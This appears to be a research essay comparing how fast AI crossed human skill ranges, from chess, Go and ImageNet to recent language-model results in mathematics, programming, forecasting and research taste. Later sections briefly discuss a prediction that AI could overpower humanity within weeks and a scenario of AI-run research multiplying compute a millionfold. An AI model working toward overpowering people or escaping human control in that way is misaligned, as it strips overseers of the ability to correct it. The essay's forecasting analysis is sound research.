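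DeepMind later limited both AlphaStar's speed and its view, and it outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. That would leave 200 players above it in a pool of 100,000. So AI had not yet reached the level of the best humans under human-like conditions when AI Impacts recorded a time for crossing the range.

For diabetic retinopathy, there is no date for when AI reached beginner level because the first automated system, in 1996, was already close to specialists. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases a grader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases the grader correctly clears. Johnson estimates that ophthalmologists average 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The 1996 system scored 88.4% and 83.5%, and Google's 2016 system scored 97.5% and 93.4% at one of its settings.

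Results from the intervening years suggest that these figures are not comparable. A 2007 system scored 86% and 77%, and a 2013 system scored 97% and 59%. The sum of the two scores fell from 172 in 1996 to 163 in 2007 and 156 in 2013, more likely because the teams tested on different images and patients than because the technology got worse. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* warns against comparing results across studies for this reason. It describes a trial of seven algorithms on the same images from 23,724 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. Google's system matched eight ophthalmologists in 2016, but that result does not show when such systems in general reached expert level.

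### The ImageNet calculation

ImageNet has much better records because teams competed every year on the same kind of test. A program is given a photograph and chooses up to five labels from a list of 1,000. Its answer counts as correct if the official label is among them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs it gets right, and the remainder is its top-5 error rate.

Few people have ever tried the ImageNet task, so AI Impacts had to find its own beginners. Its researchers and a few friends used a labelling website that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had built to measure human accuracy. The five participants scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) says that they were not a random sample and that, because there was no time limit, each person's effort depended on their patience.

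The upper mark comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), who ran the contest. They trained two annotators to recognise the categories. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%, slightly worse than the best of AI Impacts' untrained volunteers. AI Impacts used the 5.1% figure but acknowledged that nobody knows how well a talented and highly trained person could do.

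The next table compares these marks with the winning error rates. The rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, who counted only entries that used the supplied training images. The later rates come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Human marks passed for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Weakest volunteer (26%) |
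| 2012 | 16.4% | Median volunteer (19%) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Less-trained annotator (12.0%) |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Strongest volunteer (11%) |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Better-trained annotator (5.1%) |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Both annotators' answers pooled (2.4%) |

AI passed the median volunteer in 2012 and the better annotator in 2015, so AI Impacts counts three years for the crossing. It would be four years if the lower mark were the weakest volunteer, whom AI passed in 2011, and one year if it were the strongest, whom AI passed in 2014. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of four depending on which of five people who happened to be available is used as the lower mark.

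Both alternative dates depend on margins of 0.2 percentage points. The 2011 winner beat the weakest volunteer by that much, and the best 2013 entry, which used extra training images and had an error rate of 11.2%, fell short of the strongest volunteer by the same amount. If a volunteer labelled 100 images, luck alone would typically shift the score by three or four points. The contest's organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the 2011 winner and the volunteers chose from slightly different labels.

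### A higher upper mark

The date when AI reached the top of the human range is also open to dispute. In February 2015, Microsoft announced that its system had an error rate of 4.94%, the first below the 5.1% of a human annotator. That 0.16-point lead was over one person tested on 1,500 images, a sample with a sampling error of more than half a point. The lead is also smaller than the estimated share of official labels that are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that share at 0.3%, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a later estimate of 5.83%. The error rate of 3.57% that won the contest later in 2015 was much more clearly below that annotator's.

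A stronger human benchmark would put the date later. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong 2.4% of the time, and no winner had a lower error rate until 2017. But this combined score gives the two people up to ten guesses per image, while a program gets five, and the 204 images were easier than average for the program that Russakovsky and colleagues tested on them.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) accepted any label that experts judged valid, because about a fifth of ImageNet images have more than one. It also allowed only one guess per image, because five guesses can make some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five. Five of the researchers trained for the task, studying dog breeds and similar animals in particular, and then labelled 2,000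 images. They did 3 to 9 points better than the programs of early 2015, and only programs from 2020 matched the best of them.

The crossing times below combine each lower mark with each of these upper marks.

| Lower mark | Better annotator, 2015 | Both annotators pooled, 2017 | Best of five trained labellers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest volunteer, 2011 | 4 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| Median volunteer, 2012 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
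| Strongest volunteer, 2014 | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |

The figures in the last column are rough because they mix two scoring methods. Nobody has scored untrained volunteers by the stricter one. Even the 2020 date may be too early. Half of the researchers' 2,000 images came from a newer set, collected in the same way as the original. People did equally well on both sets, but every program did worse on the new one. Shankar and colleagues also expect that more training would improve the human scores.

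### Choosing marks after the fact

AI Impacts measured its untrained volunteers eight years after AI had passed them. Anyone who sets thresholds after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, choose ones that make the crossing look longer or shorter. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used the same template for ImageNet with different thresholds. It set beginner performance at about twice the human error rate and superhuman performance at half the human rate, and found that AI took four years to get from one to the other. It also treated a 5.1% error rate as average human performance, whereas AI Impacts treats it as the top of the human range.

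Rounding dates to whole years matters most when the crossing is short. A crossing recorded as three years could have taken anywhere from just over two to just under four, but an error of up to a year is small relative to a 49-year crossing.

Rating steps can also be unequal. In Go, ranks near the top appear to be closer together in skill than those lower down. On ImageNet, improving from 74% to 89% accuracy is a gain of 15 points and improving from 89% to 94.9% is a gain of about 6, yet each cuts errors by a little more than half. The choice of scale can therefore change whether AI seems to have sped up or slowed down along the way, but not the total crossing time, which depends only on the start and end dates.

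### Which fields are in the sample

Four of the six cases are games. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, points out that programs for chess, Go, poker and backgammon use different algorithms, but the problems are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions. Four slow crossings in games may therefore be little better than one as evidence about other work. A reader replying to her essay suggested that people may choose competitive games because practice makes such a difference in them. If so, part of the range in chess is the gap between untrained and trained people, and the range is weaker evidence of differences in general intelligence.

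The table of crossing times is biased towards short ones because it leaves out unfinished crossings. If AI reached beginner level in some field in 2000 and will not pass the best person until 2050, the table cannot yet include that fifty-year crossing, but it can include one that took three years. Some kinds of physical manipulation are slow crossings with no duration to record. When AI Impacts first listed its cases, it judged robots to be at the fumbling and slow end of the human range in these tasks, with no prospect of normal human ability soon.

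Grace also acknowledges that machines took years rather than decades in some easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, which AI Impacts says it has not investigated enough to include. On the quiz show Jeopardy, AI went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years. AI Impacts guesses that the whole human range would have taken at least a decade, but it has no beginner's score to check this against.

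Poker is a useful addition because it is not a board game and involves hidden information. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that the crossing took 18 years in limit Texas hold 'em, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an effectively unbeatable one in 2015. But a program can surpass the best human without being unbeatable. If the crossing ended with Polaris, a 2007 program that beat a team of six professionals, it took about ten years.

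### Years, hardware and effort

The number of years AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how quickly computers improve and how hard people work on the problem. Grace reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles in power. At that rate, going from 800 to 2,882 points would take between 35 and 69 doublings. If hardware doubled every two years, it would have doubled about 25 times in the 49 years from 1957 to 2006, enough to cover between a third and 70% of the range. Better software and bigger machines would have to account for the rest.

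Human brains may gain more from extra size than chess programs gain from extra hardware. Brain size varies among people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so on a logarithmic scale a doubling is about 7 SDs. If brain size and intelligence correlate at about one third, a doubling would add about 2 SDs of intelligence, which Grace converts to roughly 300 Elo points using an estimate she calls unjustified. An AI that gained that much per doubling could cross the chess range in seven doublings, or 14 years at the same rate of hardware progress. This calculation extends a correlation among ordinary people far beyond any brain ever measured, but it gives a reason why AI built on different principles might cross the range much faster than chess programs did.

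Effort changed even more abruptly in StarCraft. DeepMind and the game's publisher announced their project in November 2016, and AlphaStar beat MaNa 25 months later. For most of the 20 years before that victory, there was no comparable effort, and existing programs could not beat highly skilled players. On ImageNet, 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. AI crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly, while researchers were rushing into the field and generally switching to large neural networks.

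### What the cases support

The board games are good evidence against the view that AI always crosses the human range quickly. In chess, Go and draughts, AI took about thirty years or more to cross it on any plausible choice of start and end dates, provided the range starts at beginner level. AI also took longer to cross this range than to reach it. Chess programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play a complete game, and draughts programs took about five years to get there. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because counting from the first program leaves out the time spent inventing computers.

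On ImageNet, by contrast, AI took less time to cross the human range than to reach it. AI Impacts counts 14 years from LeNet, an early image classifier from 1998, to the level of the median volunteer, and three more to that of the better annotator. The crossing is shorter than those 14 years under every combination of marks above. The cases therefore give no typical crossing time that a forecaster could apply to a new field, especially one attracting far more money and computing power.

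In 2015, Grace cautiously concluded that general AI should also improve gradually if its overall ability combines many narrow skills that each cross the human range gradually and at different times. She saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than narrow ones. Language models later began passing expert baselines in many fields within a few years, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues describe in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

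## How fast language models have crossed human levels

In October 2021, OpenAI gave a small group of children aged nine to twelve a set of primary-school word problems. The children got 60% right, and OpenAI's best system got 55%. By July 2026, several AI systems had solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Language models passed the children's score in 2022 and reached a perfect olympiad score about four years later, whereas chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to best.

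The four-year figure joins two very different tests. Crossing times within one test are cleaner, though they usually cover a narrower range of people.

### Mathematics and science exams

On the MATH benchmark, a PhD student scored 40% and an IMO gold medallist scored 90%. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of the problems in September 2024. So AI passed the medallist no more than 27 months after it passed the student, although each human score comes from only one person.

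The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 problems, and only high scorers on an earlier exam may enter. A typical entrant solves about five. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, averaged 1.8. That September, o1 averaged 11.1, or 13.9 when OpenAI selected from 1,000 attempts at each problem. The higher score would have put it among the top 500 students in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists the AIME among the tests on which models reached or approached the human baseline in 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-5.2. The best students also get perfect scores, so the exam cannot show whether AI is better than they are.

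GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, has non-expert and expert scores from larger groups of people. When the test was new in late 2023, the best model scored 39%, according to Margondai and colleagues, already above the 34% that skilled non-experts scored with web access. In September 2024 o1 passed the lower of the two expert baselines, and in December o3 passed the higher one with 87.7%. Models therefore took roughly a year to go from non-expert to expert level, or somewhat longer if a model could have beaten the non-experts before the test existed.

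The IMO gives better evidence because it sets six new problems every year, worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, the standard of a silver medal, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems ran for days. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and the organisers certified the result. Every AI system failed the sixth and hardest problem that year. In 2026 multiple systems scored 42, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) names two of the developers, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, according to NDTV (2026).

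About half of all IMO contestants win a medal, so a silver-medal score is above the median. AI therefore took two years to go from beating the median contestant to matching the best. Nobody recorded when it passed the median, and even the median contestant is an exceptional mathematician for their age.

### Programming and forecasting

Language models crossed the human range even faster in programming contests. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4o did better than only 11% of competitors on Codeforces. A version of o1 with extra programming training beat 93% of them in September 2024, and o3, which OpenAI announced that December, reached the 99.8th percentile. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms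 humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). The ICPC result compares the system only with student teams, and many of the world's strongest competitive programmers have left university.

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in tournaments, are the natural upper mark for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. By then many models had overtaken the general public's median forecast, which had beaten every model about a year earlier. Extrapolating the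 trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If that estimate holds, models will have gone from the public's median to superforecaster level in about two years.

| Field | Lower mark | Upper mark | Crossing time | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | One PhD student, June 2022 | One IMO gold medallist, by September 2024 | At most 27 months | Yes |
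| AIME | Typical entrant, September 2024 | Perfect score, December 2025 | 15 months | Yes, to the exam's maximum |
| GPQA | Skilled non-experts, by late 2023 | Experts, September to December 2024 | About a year | Yes |
| IMO | Median contestant, by July 2024 | Perfect score, July 2026 | At least 2 years | Level with the best |
| Programming contests | Median Codeforces competitor, September 2024 | Best ICPC team, September 2025 | 1 year | Yes, against students |
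| Forecasting | Median of the public, 2024 to 2025 | Superforecasters | None yet | No, as of October 2025 |

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Some of the fastest progress was on a test with no usable human baseline. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The best AI score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 13% later that year, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% in early 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that it also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

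These scores come from two versions of the test. The earlier scores used 48 private problems, of which GPT-5 Pro solved six and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a revised version with 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The revision may have changed the later scores a little, but it cannot explain a rise from 38% to about 98%.

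Tier 4 can't be used to calculate a crossing time because it doesn't show when models passed the median mathematician or the best one. A single problem can take an expert weeks. At two weeks each, one person would need more than a year and a half to attempt all 41, and many would be outside their specialty. The problems have known answers, so mathematicians as a group could in principle score close to 100%, while almost everyone else would score zero. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% may already have been higher than any individual could manage.

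Epoch AI's next test consists of 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked those he thought most significant and difficult, and an AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Since no person had solved any of them, even that low score is above the human record. It doesn't show how mathematicians would have done if paid to work only on these 68 problems.

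ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules the player has to work out, has a human baseline. When it launched earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person tested, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its overall score was 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps, and 62.7% with standard software that let it keep only its own notes.

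### Research skills

The evidence is more mixed for research skills, since research, unlike contests and exams, often has no answers that testers can mark. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of what AI researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results. It uses eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The person or model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run may use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

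The human marks come from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the task's field beforehand and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert mark. With about three people per task, the top one is typically near the 80th percentile of such experts, which is above the average expert but well below the best researcher alive.

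The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach the same score as the expert. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model is twice as efficient. GPT-4 (2023) reached 0.03 times the expert's efficiency, o1 reached 0.07 times, and Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reached 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Going from half the expert's efficiency to twice it would take 28 months at the older rate and six months at the newer one.

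The same runs show no acceleration in final scores, though. Relative to the expert's, these doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both results can be right, because improvement within a run tends to slow down. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of a final score in ten hours and needs thirty more for the rest. A model that reaches 90% of that score after 40 hours has taken four times as long as the expert to get there, so its efficiency is 0.25. A slightly better model that matches the expert's final score in the same 40 hours has an efficiency of 1. Near human level, a small gain in quality can therefore look like a fourfold gain in efficiency, so a forecaster has to decide whether quality or efficiency matters.

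None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn labelled contained a component new to the literature. Nor did any of the experts' submissions, so the lack of novelty reflects the test as much as the models. The experts were better at accounting for chance. The strongest of them measured how much results varied randomly and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

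In August 2026, AI was still far behind people at deciding which problems are worth working on, a skill TasteVal doesn't test because it gives the researcher a problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

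The human score of 77% is a less reliable reference point than it looks. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored proposals that an AI had written. At first their preferences agreed with their colleagues' only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only cases where a researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher out of five. The 77% is how often researchers from outside that discussion agreed with the remaining preferences. A reader commenting on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that people had been able to confer and models had not. There is also no independent evidence of which proposals would have led to better research, so a model with better judgement than the ten researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

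### Contamination, targeted training and checkable answers

A model that saw a test's questions during training may recall the answers, and so appear to cross human levels earlier than it really does. Margondai and colleagues cite signs of this on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Given only a bug's description, models could name the faulty file far more often in the projects used for the test than in other projects. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities but 39% on a version rebuilt without past vulnerabilities. The new version may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

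FrontierMath scores may also be inflated by contamination, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, the reverse of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, and there are too few problems to rule out a modest effect.

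The crossings at the IMO and the ICPC were among the quickest, and contamination cannot explain them because the problems were new. Targeted training might partly explain them, since a developer can train a model on thousands of olympiad-style problems without showing it any from the contest itself. The resulting score is genuine, and human contestants prepare in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence of what else the model can do. *AI in 2025*, a review essay, advises against taking benchmark trends too seriously because developers are under so much pressure to raise the scores.

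The choice of fields probably matters more. Where a computer can check answers, developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and testers can score it easily. The fields with precise crossing dates are therefore likely to be those where AI improves fastest. Planned Obsolescence saw this pattern in its forecasts for 2026. By August, AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of the author's expectations, but no AI was close to being able to organise a 100-guest wedding. She noted that she had picked milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI.

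Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much a clear score helps by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks and giving models no way to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. The drop is in the expected direction, but with only four tasks it could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so 0.54 also understates how well the model compares with them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in ordinary professional work, where instructions are often vaguer still.

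Uneven ability also shows up in simple tasks. Stanford HAI reports that while AI was winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

### Comparison with the board games

On tasks with checkable answers, AI systems now cross human levels much faster than they did in board games. Margondai and colleagues estimate that systems usually take one to two years to go from well below expert level to expert level or above. Part of the difference is that most recent crossings are measured from the level of strong students or contest entrants, while the board-game crossings are measured from that of beginners.

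The IMO crossing begins among exceptional people, so it can be roughly compared with chess progress from grandmaster level upward. Chess programs gained about 42 Elo points a year on average between 1957 and 2006. At that pace, going from 2,500 points, the usual requirement for a grandmaster, to the human record of 2,882 would take about nine years, compared with about two for the IMO crossing. But Go programs climbed through the professional ranks in six months, so this comparison supports only limited conclusions.

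The four years language models took to go from a child's arithmetic to a perfect IMO score cover closer to the whole human range, and are still far shorter than the thirty or more years in chess, Go and draughts. But that figure depends on counting only language models. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved school algebra problems written in a restricted form of English. AI Impacts allows different systems to set the start and end dates, so counting STUDENT as a beginner would make the crossing 62 years. Unlike the early chess programs, which played the whole game, STUDENT could read only a few sentence patterns, and a child would have beaten it on any ordinary set of problems, so there is good reason to start from 2022 instead.

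AI took three years to cross the human range on ImageNet, finishing in 2015, which is closer to the pace of the recent cases than to that of the board games. The faster pace therefore seems to have begun before language models, with large neural networks and the money and computing power that followed them. It may not extend to work like judging research proposals, where AI had not reached the upper mark by August 2026 and the full crossing could take a long time.

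### Crossing time as a share of AI's history

In 2025, Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, but he argued that the crossing took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered on the question, apparently about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

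These shares count AI's history from 1950, as he does, so seven per cent is a little over five of the 75 years. His measure is a reasonable test of the original diagram, which compared the width of the human range with the distance AI had to travel to reach it.

| Field | Crossing time | Age of AI at the end | Share of AI's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 38 years | 44 years | 86% |
| Chess | 49 years | 56 years | 88% |
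| Go | Over 30 years | 67 years | Over 45% |
| ImageNet | 3 years | 65 years | 5% |
| Mathematics, from child to perfect IMO score | 4 years | 76 years | 5% |

The board games are evidence against his claim, while the later cases support it. However, a crossing of the same length takes up a smaller share of AI's history as the field gets older, even if crossings don't get faster. A five-year crossing would have taken up half of AI's history if it ended in 1960, but under 7% if it ended in 2026.

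Counting years also gives a year in the 1960s the same weight as one in the 2020s, when AI research had far more people and computers. If the resources going into the field doubled every year, a crossing that took the last five years would span a small fraction of AI's history but about 97% of all the resources ever put into it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, regarded the village idiot and Einstein claim as the most obvious thing Yudkowsky and his allies got wrong about AI, and complained that they had never publicly addressed the mistake. When someone suggested that five or ten years might still count as short, he replied that this was true on a cosmic scale, but that he had understood Yudkowsky to be making a much stronger prediction, that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Shlegeris once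 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and he argued that many of the forecasts people around the institute made at the time make sense only on that reading.

Calendar time gives researchers a chance to correct one generation of systems before the next, so Shlegeris's unit is the better one. Several generations of models came out in the two years between silver-medal and perfect scores at the IMO, and researchers could study each of them.

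Other defenders of the diagram say that language models are the wrong test of it. They argue that a model imitating human text quickly reaches an ordinary human level, then improves more slowly because little text captures the thinking of the best people. An AI that did not learn by imitation, they say, might still cross the range very fast. Critics see no sign of this slowdown, since measured performance has kept rising fairly steadily as developers add computing power.

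## Standard deviations, ranks and ratios as units of human skill

A crossing time measures the years between two human marks, but not how far apart the marks are. That distance can be stated as a difference in rank, as a number of standard deviations (SDs) on an assumed normal distribution, or as a ratio of output. All three units rank people in the same order, but a gap that is large in one unit can be small in another.

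Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research illustrates ranks and SDs with a profession of 2 million people. The last column below, derived from the normal distribution, shows the improvement in rank from each extra SD.

| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank over one SD lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | About 300,000 | 3-fold |
| 2 | About 50,000 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17-fold |
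| 4 | 63 | 43-fold |
| 5 | Just above the best person | 110-fold |

Moving from the median to 1 SD above it covers the same distance on the SD scale as moving from 4 SDs to 5. The first move takes a person past nearly 700,000 colleagues and the second past about 60, but the second improves the person's rank by a far larger factor.

To turn either move into a ratio of output, we also need to know how output rises with ability. Suppose the median member finishes 10 jobs a month and each SD adds two more. The lower move then raises output by 20% and the upper one by 11%. If each SD doubles output instead, the lower move takes a person from 10 jobs a month to 20, and the upper one from 160 to 320. Estimates of the real ratios rest largely on proxies such as pay. Some scales don't allow ratios. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so a chess player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good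 as one rated 1,400.

### What a tenfold increase in effective compute buys

In June 2025 Greenblatt used these units to estimate how much AI improves when better algorithms raise effective compute tenfold. He guesses that developers could get three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast, along with a gain in quality that he expresses as either a 20-fold improvement in rank or about 1.2 SDs. He intends the rank figure to apply only once AI is in roughly the top quarter of a profession.

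The two versions match at about 1.5 SDs above the median, or around rank 130,000 in the profession of 2 million, where a gain of 1.2 SDs is also a 20-fold gain in rank. Higher up, the SD version implies faster progress. From rank 63, a 20-fold gain takes an AI to about third place, while a gain of 1.2 SDs takes it to 5.2 SDs above the median, beyond the best person in the profession.

To describe performance beyond the best person, Greenblatt imagines other Earths, each with its own 2 million professionals. Someone 6 SDs above the median would be the best across about 500 Earths combined, and someone at 7 SDs would be the best across 400,000. When progress is measured in ranks, each tenfold increase in compute divides the share of people still better than the AI by 20, but when it is measured in SDs, the divisor keeps growing, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and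 faster.

The difference becomes enormous over several increases. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would rise a millionfold in the first year after AI takes over AI research, if developers went as fast as possible. He supposes AI would start that year about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. Six 20-fold gains in rank would make it as good as the best researcher across several million Earths. Six gains of 1.2 SDs would put it about 11 SDs above the median, and a strict normal distribution would produce such a person only once in more than a billion trillion Earths. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably runs out at 7 to 9 SDs, in which case no number of Earths would produce such a person.

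In his calculation, the number of these systems would also grow, from 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed to 20 million working at 200 times. He rounds the final figures up, since his own multipliers give about 15 million copies at 190 times.

### Where each unit fits

Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, mainly because progress measured by rank seems to him too slow beyond the human range. In Go, for example, he guesses that the best program anyone could now build with a large budget is three to eight tenfold increases past the point where AI first beat the best human. He also guesses that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If each tenfold increase brings a 20-fold gain in rank, three increases reach only the best player from 8,000 Earths, but eight reach the best from 26 billion. The example is therefore much stronger if the true number of increases is near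 three.

*Truth From Zero* (2017) puts the Go rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above that of the best human. Under the usual Elo formula, a player 1,500 points behind would be expected to win about one game in 5,600.

Greenblatt expects ranks to be more accurate than SDs around the level of the best humans. AI has historically taken longer to get through that region than a steady gain in SDs would predict. The two units give very different estimates for Codeforces, where OpenAI's o3 reached the 99.8th percentile. *Scaling inference* describes o3 as the 175th best competitive programmer in the world. These figures imply a field of about 88,000 people, in which the best person would be about 1.4 SDs above o3. To match that person, o3 would have needed about 14 times as much effective compute if each tenfold increase adds 1.2 SDs, or about 50 times as much if each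 tenfold increase improves rank 20-fold.

### The exam results behind the estimate

The figure of roughly 1 SD per tenfold increase comes first from a comparison of two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams written for people. The method converts each model's percentile into SDs from the median, assuming a normal distribution, and takes the difference. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th percentile (0.25 SDs below the median) and GPT-4 at the 83rd (0.95 SDs above it), a gain of 1.2 SDs.

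OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a single percentile each for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on seven exams. The table uses the version of GPT-4 that could not accept images, as Greenblatt does, because GPT-3.5 couldn't accept them either.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for lawyers) | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
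| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| SAT Math (university admission) | 70th | 89th | 0.7 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 87th | 93rd | 0.3 |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th | 0 |

The average gain is 1.0 SD, which supports Greenblatt's reading even though his list omits the bar exam, which has the largest gain here, and GRE Writing, which has the smallest. His list does include AP Calculus, a school exam on which he estimates a gain of 1.9 SDs. That estimate is uncertain because GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade, which places it only somewhere in the bottom 7%. The gain could be as small as 1.3 SDs.

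Dividing by the increase in compute adds more uncertainty. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Greenblatt relies on an estimate that GPT-3.5 used about a tenth as much, and on GPT-3.5's price per token, which was about a twentieth of GPT-4's. He concludes that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. On that estimate, the average gain across the exams is 0.7 to 1.0 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute, and gains on single exams range from zero to 2.6 SDs.

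### Programming, mathematics and Go

Greenblatt checked the estimate against OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3, and found that each seemed about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) places them at the 62nd, 89th and 99.8th percentiles on Codeforces. By the same conversion, o1 gained 0.9 SDs over o1-preview, and o3 gained 1.65 SDs over o1.

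He also thinks SDs fit these gaps better than ranks do. The share of competitors ahead of the AI fell 3.5-fold between o1-preview and o1 and 55-fold between o1 and o3, so the gains in rank were much less even than the gains in SDs. But he expects steady gains in rank to begin only once an AI reaches the top quarter, and o1-preview was well outside it. That leaves only the step from o1 to o3 for testing the rank version, and one step can't show whether gains are steady.

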